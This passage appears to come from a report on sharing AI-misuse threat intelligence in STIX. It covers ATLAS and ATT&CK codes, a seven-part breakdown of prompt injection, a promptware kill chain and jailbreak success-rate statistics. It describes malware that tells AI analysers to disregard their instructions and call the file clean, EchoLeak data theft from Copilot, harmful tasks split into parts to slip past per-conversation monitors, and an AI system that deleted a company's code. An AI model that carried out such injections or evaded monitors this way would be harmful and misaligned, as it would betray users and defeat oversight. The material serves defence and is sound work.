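    "requested_model": "gemini-1.5-flash-latest",
    "identification_basis": "text in malware"
  }
}
```

The software object here would name Google and Gemini 1.5 Flash but leave the version empty, because the alias does not specify it. If Google later finds the version in its logs, it can publish its own observed-data object that refers to the same file and gives the exact version, with "developer log" as the basis.

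## Describing techniques instead of wording

An attacker can reword a prompt in seconds and switch to another model in an afternoon, but changing the whole plan takes longer. A recruitment scam needs a believable job advert whichever model writes it. A developer can therefore share what the attacker was trying to do and how, without the exact wording. Security teams call this information tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs.

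Describing techniques is especially useful when an attacker uses several companies' models. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered material from a breach of several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, says that the unknown intruder used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI could have recorded the same techniques even though they would have logged different prompts.

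### Linking an indicator to a technique

STIX has an object for techniques, the attack pattern. It has a name, a description and references to outside catalogues. This one refers to an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue:

```json
{
  "type": "attack-pattern",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "attack-pattern--[UUID]",
  "created": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
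  "name": "Generate Malicious Commands",
  "external_references": [
    { "source_name": "mitre-atlas", "external_id": "AML.T0102" }
  ]
}
```

An "indicates" relationship connects an indicator to the attack pattern, and a "uses" relationship connects a threat actor or campaign to it. An analyst can then find every indicator and actor linked to the technique, even if their prompts share no words.

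Describing techniques works best when everyone refers to the same object. MITRE publishes ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusion techniques, as STIX data. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS is also available in STIX 2.1. A company can therefore use the identifier of MITRE's attack-pattern object instead of creating a new object. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, also distributes the ATLAS codes for MISP, a widely used sharing platform.

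Technique codes are more stable than technique names. In CIRCL's 2024 copy of ATLAS, AML.T0001 is "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis", while MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) calls it "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis".

Codes can change as well. ATT&CK v19, released on 28 April 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). According to Hermes Codex, MITRE also merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) into a new one, T1685. MITRE's data include the replacement for a revoked entry, so software that checks for it can follow the change. A company that keeps its codes in a spreadsheet has to make the change by hand and needs to know which ATT&CK version the sender used.

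### What ATLAS and ATT&CK cover

ATT&CK describes what intruders do to company networks, phones and industrial equipment. Its tactics are goals, such as getting into a network, and its techniques are ways of reaching them. Version 20, released in October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

ATLAS has the same layout but covers AI systems. It grew from 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), to 84 in November, by Vectra AI's count. MITRE grades the evidence for each technique, from "Feasible" if it has worked in research to "Realized" if attackers have used it. Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS now has a filter for these grades, which a recipient could use to set aside techniques that nobody has yet seen outside a laboratory.

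The 16 tactics in ATLAS mostly treat AI as the target. Under Initial Access, for example, the attacker is trying to get into an AI system, and under Impact the attacker is trying to disrupt or destroy one. Neither describes someone who asks Claude for a phishing email. But both catalogues now also have entries for attackers who use AI:

| Entry | What the attacker does | MITRE's example |
|---|---|---|
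| ATT&CK T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence | Obtains an AI tool to help with an operation | Contagious Interview, which appears to have made images and other content with AI |
| ATT&CK T1682, Query Public AI Services | Researches targets with a chatbot | APT42, which searched for official email addresses |
| ATT&CK T1683, Generate Content | Prepares content for an operation | None given here |
| ATLAS AML.T0102, Generate Malicious Commands | Has a model write commands during an attack | APT28, with the malware LAMEHUG |
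| ATLAS AML.T0051.000, Direct | Enters a prompt that subverts or misuses a model | None given here |

The entries overlap. LAMEHUG is another name for PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Generate Malicious Commands* gives it as an example, and MITRE also lists it under Artificial Intelligence in ATT&CK. ATLAS has another entry for obtaining generative AI, which PromptRiskDB's *Generative AI* reproduces. Two companies could report the same malware under different codes, and a search for either code would miss one of the reports. A sender can avoid this by linking the indicator to both entries.

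Version 20 of ATT&CK added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions, and both names suggest attacks on AI. MITRE's ATLAS entry for direct prompt injection, *Direct*, is broader. It includes a user who misuses the model to generate harmful content, so a developer could use it to label a jailbreak. A polite request that the model answers fits less well, because the user has injected nothing.

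ATT&CK's detection advice shows why developers' records would be useful. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) tells network defenders that they can't see much of attackers' use of these services, and advises them to look for related stages such as phishing. Developers may see only the attackers' research, so a shared code would give both sides a better chance of connecting it with the attack.

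Neither catalogue covers every kind of misuse well. For fraud, Cunningham points to MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, which catalogues fraudsters' tactics and techniques. DISARM, another public catalogue, covers influence operations. When a user seeks help with a pathogen, Cisco's classification has a category for biological weapons, but it names the harm without describing how the user pursued it.

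### The 2024 list

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers from several countries had been using OpenAI's models. Microsoft published a list of nine techniques alongside the report, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance", "LLM-supported social engineering" and "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". Microsoft wanted MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or ATLAS.

MITRE adopted much of the content of Microsoft's list but not its names for the techniques. The ATT&CK entry for Artificial Intelligence mentions reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering and vulnerability research as things an attacker might use a model for. MITRE added a separate entry for AI-assisted reconnaissance in March 2026, two years after Microsoft's list. One of its examples is the North Korean group Kimsuky, which used language models to find think tanks and experts to target. Microsoft had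 described the same behaviour in 2024, calling the group Emerald Sleet.

MITRE has not made an AI version of every existing technique, which seems sensible. A phishing email does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and a security team can respond to it the same way. But a record with the codes for phishing, malware and AI doesn't show whether the model wrote the email, the malware or both, so whoever shares the record has to explain that in the description.

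### Mapping 832 accounts

Anthropic has tried technique labels on 832 banned accounts for which it had enough detail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 actions, and every one fitted an existing category.

Some labels are weak indicators of how dangerous a user is. For example, 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic devised the score, so the difference reflects which accounts its analysts would worry about rather than which did the most damage.

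The number of techniques is a poor guide to risk too. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK code for this orchestration and called for new categories. The prompt-injection entries that MITRE added in October do not cover orchestration.

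Anthropic's data also show how quickly codes can go out of date. Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK and labeled 54.9% of the accounts with T1562, "impaired defenses". Version 19 had already replaced that code by the time Anthropic published, so a recipient who searched the data for the new code, T1685, would find nothing.

### The seven components of a prompt injection

A catalogue code identifies a technique but reveals little about how a particular attack worked. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), Jeremy McHugh proposes a more detailed description. McHugh works at Preamble, which reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022. He complains that analysts can divide an ordinary software exploit into parts but still describe a prompt injection by quoting it.

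The model has seven components. Five describe the artifact, meaning the text or file that carries the attack, and two describe its environment:

| Component | Part of | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Artifact | The harmless-looking content around the instruction, such as a CV |
| Concealment | Artifact | How the attacker hid or disguised it, such as white text on a white page |
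| Context-break | Artifact | The part meant to end the model's current task and make what follows look like a new order |
| Privilege escalation | Artifact | Whether the text tries to overcome the model's refusals, misuses permissions it already has, or both |
| Payload | Artifact | What the attacker wants the model to do |
| Delivery vector | Environment | Direct if the attacker types the prompt, indirect if the model finds it in an email, web page or file |
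| Return channel | Environment | How the result reaches the attacker, if it does |

An extra field, persistence, shows whether the instruction survives the session, for example in the model's memory or a settings file.

The payload holds an ordered list of intents, because one step often depends on another. An attacker might first ask an AI agent which tools it can use and then tell it to read certain files. Each intent belongs to a class, such as reconnaissance or data theft, and can also include the attacker's target tool or intended effect.

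McHugh's central rule is that prompts with the same intent get the same label, even if they share no words. For example, an attacker's requests for "current customer info" and "the active account record" would both get the label "show_current_customer_information". The exact wording goes in a separate field, and what the system did in response can go in a third.

This rule avoids the main weakness of exact matching and does not depend on anyone's embedding model. But a person or a language model has to read and label a prompt before a search for the label can find it, so the recipient still needs a detection rule to pick the prompt out of its traffic.

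McHugh is less clear about when two whole attacks count as the same technique. In one passage, they must have the same delivery vector, context-break, type of privilege escalation, ordered intents and return channel, but the findings leave out the delivery vector. An instruction that a user types and the same instruction in an email would therefore be two techniques under the first test, but could be one under the second. Companies that wanted to merge their records would have to choose which test to use.

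### A malware sample as a record

In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal. Check Point Research found that it contained a message telling any AI model that analysed it to disregard its earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. The message did not work on the models that Check Point tested.

In McHugh's format, the record looks roughly like this, without the text of the message:

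```json
{
  "delivery": { "vector": "indirect", "channel": "sample_ingest" },
  "persistence": "none",
  "carrier": "malware binary",
  "concealment": "string assembled while the program runs",
  "context_break": "order to disregard earlier instructions",
  "privilege_escalation": "alignment_bypass",
  "payload": {
    "intents": [
      {
        "class": "security_subversion",
        "tool_target": null,
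        "sink": "none",
        "arg_abuse": null,
        "effect": "mark_benign"
      }
    ],
    "tool_surface": [],
    "text": "[withheld]"
  },
  "return_channel": null
}
```

The return channel is null because the attacker wants a wrong verdict and doesn't need an answer. Another criminal with the same intent could write the message in Korean and hide it in a PDF. An analyst who searched for the intent "mark_benign" would find both records.

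The field for alignment bypass, which means overcoming a model's refusals, is open to argument. McHugh lists the sample as a weak attempt at bypass in the table of cases but doesn't mention this in the longer discussion. Models don't normally refuse to call a file harmless, so a second analyst could reasonably enter null.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, is a clearer case of misused permissions. An attacker sent an email whose hidden purpose was to make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot already had access to that data, so the attacker did not need to overcome a refusal. The email repeated its instructions under many different headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. The record can cover all these variations with a single intent, whereas a pattern based on wording would have to match each one.

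STIX can already hold some of the Check Point record. It can represent the malware as a file object and use a relationship to link it to an attack pattern for indirect prompt injection. It has no dedicated properties for most of the other fields. McHugh presents the JSON as an illustration rather than an exchange format and recommends translating it into STIX, but leaves the extension definition for future work. Until someone writes that definition, a company would need a private extension to hold those fields.

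### The Promptware Kill Chain

McHugh's components are the parts of a single attack, whatever order they act in. Security teams also use kill chains, which divide an operation into stages. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to prompts that behave like malware, which they call promptware. They give seven stages:

1. Initial access: the malicious prompt reaches the model.
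2. Privilege escalation: the prompt overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt gets the model to find out what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the prompt remains in the model's memory or in documents it consults.
5. Command and control: the model receives new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other apps or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the data, the money or whatever else the attack was for.

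In an ordinary intrusion, reconnaissance comes first, but here it follows access because the attacker uses the injected prompt to carry it out. Brodt and colleagues stress that attackers can skip or combine stages. EchoLeak, for example, did not need the second stage.

The paper examines 36 studies and real incidents and finds that attacks grew longer, from three stages in early cases to five in recent ones. Its abstract counts at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while its introduction counts at least 15. The discrepancy does not affect the general trend, but it suggests that deciding which stages an attack passed through takes some judgement.

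McHugh provides a table for converting between the two schemes, in which components and stages have a many-to-many relationship. A team that wants to interrupt an attack can use the stages to see where its defences are weak, but a team that wants to know whether two attacks are related needs the components.

The stages are easier to put into STIX. Attack patterns and indicators already have a field for the name of a kill chain and a phase within it, and the standard accepts any kill chain. An indicator for the Check Point sample could include these lines without an extension:

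```json
"kill_chain_phases": [
  { "kill_chain_name": "promptware", "phase_name": "initial-access" },
  { "kill_chain_name": "promptware", "phase_name": "actions-on-objective" }
]
```

The companies would only have to agree on the spelling.

### Whether people would label alike

A shared label is useful only if different analysts would choose it for the same attack. McHugh gives rules for hard cases, such as labeling a passage as the carrier if it would look like ordinary work without the malicious instruction. A passage can also have several labels. For example, a switch into German might both hide an instruction and mark the start of a new one.

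McHugh still expects disagreement, particularly about where one objective ends and the next begins. One analyst might record "find the customer database and copy it" as two intents and another as one. McHugh's test for matching techniques compares the ordered lists, so the two analysts' records would count as different techniques. McHugh does not report an experiment in which several people labelled the same attacks, so the size of the problem is unknown.

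The best evidence that labels help comes from an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues, which McHugh cites. They sorted jailbreak methods into seven families and gave GPT-5 the classification as a guide for spotting jailbreaks. Its detection result rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. This substantial gain supports McHugh's general claim that structure helps with recognition. It doesn't validate the seven components, because Giarrusso and colleagues used different categories that also happen to number seven. They also tested whether a model could spot jailbreaks, not whether two companies could describe an attack in the same way.

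McHugh leaves two tasks for later: testing a classifier that assigns the labels automatically, and studying how the components relate to success on different models. In the meantime, McHugh recommends recording an expected range of success rates instead of a yes or no.

### When the model simply complies

McHugh designed the components for prompt injection, but in much of the misuse that developers report, the user is the offender and the model follows the user's instructions. The table applies the components to three cases from earlier in the report. The recruitment scam is the invented case. GTG-20006, the group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware, carried out the intrusion.

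| Component | Recruitment scam | Extracting Claude's reasoning | Espionage by GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | None | An ordinary-looking question | None |
| Concealment | None | Splitting the work between two sessions | None |
| Context-break | None | None | None |
| Privilege escalation | None | Arguably alignment bypass | None, if Claude complied |
| Payload | Polish a job advert | Obtain hidden reasoning | Register domains, send phishing emails, rebuild malware, sort stolen data |
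| Delivery vector | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Return channel | The reply | The reply | The reply |

The scheme works reasonably well for reasoning extraction, which is both an attack on the model and a misuse of it. For the other two, delivery and return are the same in almost every case, so recording them gives the recipient no information. The first four rows are empty, which leaves only the payload.

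Even the payload needs a new vocabulary. McHugh's classes are reconnaissance, data theft, action, persistence, denial of service and subverting security tools, and none of them fits a fraudulent advert or advice on a toxin. McHugh's own entry for one family of jailbreaks gives the payload as "harmful completion", which isn't one of these classes. Some of the classes also have the wrong meaning for an intrusion. "Reconnaissance" means trying to learn what the AI agent can reach, whereas GTG-20006 already controlled its agents and wanted to learn about other people's networks.

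The kill chain has a similar problem. A customer with a valid account can submit a prompt directly, and if the model complies, there is no refusal to overcome, so the first two stages are left blank. ATT&CK is a better guide to the later stages of an intrusion, because they take place on the victim's computers.

The ordered list of intents is still worth keeping. A developer could fill it with ATT&CK codes for intrusions and with codes from other catalogues for fraud or propaganda. For GTG-20006, part of the list might read:

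```json
"attack_version": "20.0",
"intents": ["T1583", "T1566", "T1587.001"]
```

These codes stand for acquiring infrastructure, phishing and developing malware. The list would keep the sequence that a set of separate attack patterns loses, but it would still need an extension. The list also can't show a loop such as GTG-20006's repeated rebuilding, so the sender would have to describe the loop in words, or the extension would need a field for repeated steps.

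McHugh uses "intent" for what the prompt asks the model to do, so these labels cannot distinguish the scammer from the honest employer either. To label one request as fraud, the developer needs evidence from outside the prompt, such as 29 linked accounts or a complaint from someone who paid for a job that didn't exist. The developer can then set the confidence on the link between the indicator and the technique to reflect the strength of that evidence.

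## Model behaviour that cyber-observables do not capture

When the bank shared the domain updates.example.com, every recipient could use it in the same way. The domain was a single item, its spelling never changed, any bank could search its own logs for it, and criminals controlled it. STIX does not list these four properties as requirements, but its patterns, computed identifiers and sightings work best when all of them hold. Even ordinary evidence can lack one of them, as with the florist's hijacked website, which belonged to a victim.

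Cyber-observables fail far more often with AI models. A harmful result may come from twenty requests that each look innocent. A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another, so a recipient who tries the prompt once learns little. A model can also do damage when nobody has attacked or misused it.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at that setting, GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs of an identical prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

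A security team can usually ignore a change in a reply's wording, but not a change from refusal to compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and random seed. A language model graded every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one grade. At temperature zero, the figure was still 5% to 12%.

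Some of these changes came from the grader rather than the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, one grader found changes in 27% of the requests and another in 32%. Stability also varied with the subject of the request. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as unstable but none of the 15 about self-harm. All four models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial models.

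This variation makes a STIX sighting hard to interpret. A recipient who tries a shared jailbreak once and gets a refusal could honestly report a sighting with a count of zero. But if the jailbreak works 6% of the time, the recipient would need 49 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

### Twelve successes in 200 trials

Suppose a developer sends one jailbreak to one model 200 times and gets a harmful answer 12 times. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result on a stated model and setup, is 12/200, or 6%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different number, so the recipient also needs a range. A standard way to calculate one is the Wilson interval:

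```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the centre is 6.83% and the half-width is 3.36 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

The method also works when an attack fails in every trial. For 0 successes in 200 trials, the interval runs from 0% to 1.9%, so the developer could not rule out a jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts.

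For rare harms, a test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark. If all 520 answers are harmless, the odds that the model answers harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, fall only to 77% of what they were. By the same formula, cutting those odds to a tenth would take about 4,600 prompts. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts are enough. Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts if their methods often succeed against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones.

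These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is reasonable for 200 separate runs of one prompt but not for 20 prompts run ten times each. One of the 20 prompts might succeed in all ten runs, another in two, and the other 18 in none. The total is again 12 in 200, but the recipient would urgently want to know about the prompt that succeeded every time.

### One attempt or the best of 392

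Published success rates often measure different quantities under the same name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method in effect had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one harmful reply to succeed, while the second had one attempt.

A jailbreak that works 6% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader.

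They also found that many of these supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions. Answering such a question is not a failure, but it still raises the model's score.

Grading errors can greatly distort a low rate. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of harmful answers but also marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. An observed rate of 6% would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.2%, and roughly ten of the 12 successes would be harmless answers marked as harmful. The size of the error can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

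### What a behaviour record needs

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to elicit the harm, how they scored the answers, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how they chose the samples. A record that contains only "6%" is therefore of little use to another company.

STIX has no object for a test of this kind, but an extension could add one. The names of the type and its new fields are invented here:

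```json
{
  "type": "ai-behaviour-test",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "ai-behaviour-test--[UUID]",
  "created": "2026-11-20T10:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-20T10:00:00.000Z",
  "model_ref": "software--[UUID]",
  "prompt_refs": ["ai-prompt--[UUID]"],
  "setup": "temperature 1.0, no system prompt, no tools",
  "test_date": "2026-11-18",
  "trials": 200,
  "attempts_per_trial": 1,
  "successes": 12,
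  "success_rule": "reply gives usable help with the fraud",
  "grader": "two analysts, who read every reply",
  "confidence": 95,
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--[UUID]": { "extension_type": "new-sdo" }
  }
}
```

The recipient can calculate the rate and the interval from the two counts, so the record doesn't need fields for them. The sender can give the prompt's identifier without its text. If the test used several prompts, the sender should make a separate record for each, so that the recipient can tell which one worked.

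The confidence value of 95 describes how certain the sender is about the record, so it can't represent the success rate of 6%. If the sender put the rate in that field instead, software that displays the Admiralty scale would label a carefully measured result "Improbable", and a rate of 0.4% would have to be rounded to zero.

The confidence field cannot replace the number of trials either, because a single score cannot express both the rate and the precision of the measurement. A result of 120 successes in 2,000 trials is also 6%, but its interval is much narrower, from about 5.0% to 7.1%.

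### Harm in pieces

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT beforehand, but his reported questions were about targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks rather than how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of misuse that no single prompt reveals.

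Researchers assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models usually get wrong. A weak model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, asked a stronger model each part, and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions correctly when asked directly. By splitting the questions, the attacker got about 51% right. Lucky guesses may explain some of this gain, but it is too large to be all luck.

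The parts were also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter that checked one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the split requests. A larger model scored 0.71 on single prompts and 0.86 when it was also given the same user's most suspicious earlier prompts. An attacker could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, and using earlier prompts works only if the developer can tell which requests come from the same person.

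*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without that last condition. An AI supervisor received difficult hacking exercises and passed small tasks to more capable agents under separate accounts. The supervisor's model could solve none of the exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% with the agents, which never saw the whole task. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught about a fifth of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates, but it caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

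Their alternative monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%. At that rate, about 400 harmless conversations would be wrongly refused for every 272 harmful ones. The alternative monitor's advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic, and a large developer has far more harmless traffic than they simulated.

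Over two months, six testers attacked the new monitor more than 100,000 times, and it helped against ordinary jailbreaks too. The testers kept reusing variants of the same attack under different accounts. If real attackers did the same across companies, they would leave traces that companies sharing indicators could compare.

### Flagged, refused or completed

A monitor's alert does not show that any harm occurred. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They checked whether each monitor's first alert fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal.

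Most monitors were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones but poor at timing their alerts. On split-up tasks, even the best monitor raised its first alert within the right period in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most mistimed alerts came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent had refused the request. In one test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, against a false-alarm target of 10%. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results, so the figures for real conversations may differ.

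A shared record should have a field for the outcome, with separate values for "flagged", "refused" and "completed". A refused request can still be evidence of intent, as it was when the Malaysian operator reworded requests that Claude had declined. But a company that counts every alert as misuse will greatly overstate how much misuse occurred.

### Recording the pieces

STIX can describe a split-up task after someone has discovered it. Its grouping object collects objects that share a context, so a developer could put all the prompts and accounts from one operation into a single grouping. The grouping doesn't preserve their order, so recording it would need an extension.

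When someone splits a harmful task into separate questions, the developer should not turn each question into an indicator. A question about how a virus enters cells may be one of twelve steps towards a weapon, but an indicator for it would also match questions from biology students.

Attackers can also divide the work between rival developers' models, as the Chinese dating studio did with its chat, photographs and scoring of faces. Each developer would then have a grouping of one or two harmless items or, more likely, no grouping at all. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that request records alone cannot show whether unlinked accounts are pooling their answers, so developers need other evidence, such as verified identities. Payment details or a shared proxy might provide it, but someone has to suspect a connection before comparing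 them.

### When the safeguards change

A jailbreak that worked in 12 of 200 attempts on 18 November may not work at all on 19 November if the developer updates its safety filter overnight. A faulty update may make the jailbreak work more often.

As with the florist's domain, the sender can keep the test record and put the claim that the model is vulnerable in a separate indicator with an end date.

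Choosing the end date is harder. A developer knows when it updates its own safeguards, but a security firm that tests someone else's model usually does not. The firm could set a short period, perhaps a week or two, and test again before renewing the claim. Retesting at 200 trials per prompt soon becomes expensive, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous prompts.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

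Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an entry from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of weaknesses in AI systems. The entry describes a small model that rates text as positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country the user filled in. Nobody had attacked the model, and the user who noticed the problem wasn't trying to misuse it.

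Other failures do more damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The paper distinguishes issues, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from near misses, in which harm could have occurred but did not, and harm events, in which harm occurred.

STIX does not require a threat actor in every record, so a company could describe the deleted code without inventing one. But the available objects fit badly. The vulnerability object is for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and the biased film ratings offered none. STIX 2.1 also has an incident object, but OASIS left it as a stub with little more than a name and a description.

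An extension could add fields for the intended behaviour, the actual behaviour and the people affected, but a security team probably wouldn't want such a record. The bank's analysts can block a domain, but they can't correct the bias in a model's ratings. Only the developer and the companies that have built the model into their products can do that, and they may not subscribe to a threat feed.

### Incident and flaw-report formats

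Several organisations already collect reports of this kind. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and then built their own, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. The table gives their counts for five formats, including FLARE-AI itself and a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Format | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
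|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| MITRE ATLAS incident form | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

All five can hold reports that involve no attacker, but their purposes differ. AVID classifies weaknesses under security, ethics and performance, so the film-rating bias fits easily. But AVID is small, with 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website when Krawczyk and colleagues counted them.

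The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, and it records events rather than weaknesses. Each entry has a title, a date, a description, the system involved, the company that deployed it and the people harmed. Fields for the type of harm, the attacker's intent and the technical cause are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors rarely fill them in. The database is therefore poorly suited to software that needs to compare causes, though it is a good source of examples.

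The OECD framework covers more kinds of information than any other existing system in the comparison. It is meant to let countries and institutions report incidents in the same way. It had no public submission form when Longpre and colleagues examined it, although some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally. It would suit a government comparing harms across industries better than a developer trying to warn a rival about a jailbreak the same day.

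FLARE-AI comes closest to a behaviour record. Reporters indicate early on whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and then see only the relevant questions. They can send the resulting machine-readable file to several developers and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues describe conversions to formats used by AVID and by two American security bodies, CERT and CISA, but STIX is not among the formats they name.

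Even FLARE-AI allows vague rates. The sample report gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which could mean 6% or one in a million. Optional fields can hold statistical measures and steps for reproducing the flaw, but the sample omits the statistics. It also names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while its description gives results for two older models, ada and babbage, so a recipient who read only the model field would test the wrong model.

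Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's name, version, means of access and location, but most existing forms ask only for the name or leave the rest to free text. The researchers checked the forms for severity, prevalence and steps to reproduce, but not for the number of trials and successes. Statistical reports are feasible. At a 2024 hacking event in Las Vegas, participants had to submit statistically valid evidence of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

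Developers have little reason to rebuild these formats inside STIX. They could put the test counts in a STIX extension and cite the AVID or AI Incident Database entry for the wider harm.

### Context that no field can supply

An extension can solve some of these problems completely and others only in part:

| Problem | What an extension can hold | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary between runs | Setup, trials, successes and grader | Nothing, if the sender ran enough trials |
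| Safeguards change | The test date | Notice of another company's update |
| One task, many accounts | The prompts in order, and the accounts | Proof that the same person controls them |
| One task, several developers | References to each company's records | Someone who notices that they belong together |
| No attacker | Intended behaviour, actual behaviour and harm | A recipient who can fix the model |
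| Same words, different users | The sender's verdict and reasons | The knowledge of the user behind that verdict |

The last row matters most in biology. The grant application about the chikungunya virus looked suspicious because of the applicants' link to a military research institute. Another developer could receive the same application from a civilian university and have no reason to be concerned. A field called "intent" could contain the word "weapon", but the recipient would have to trust the sender's judgment.

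Some AI misuse may leave few cyber-observables to share. Someone who asks a model about a pathogen needs no malware, control server or fake website, and may use an ordinary paid account. The text of the questions is often the only evidence, and it may itself be dangerous. Brown and colleagues offer their full set of biology questions only under controlled access. FLARE-AI is stricter with child sexual abuse material. It blocks the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime.

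Influence operations usually leave more traces, such as websites and social media accounts, but these may not reveal what is wrong. The sham research centre in Latin America deceived readers about who was behind the work, and the articles did not reveal this.

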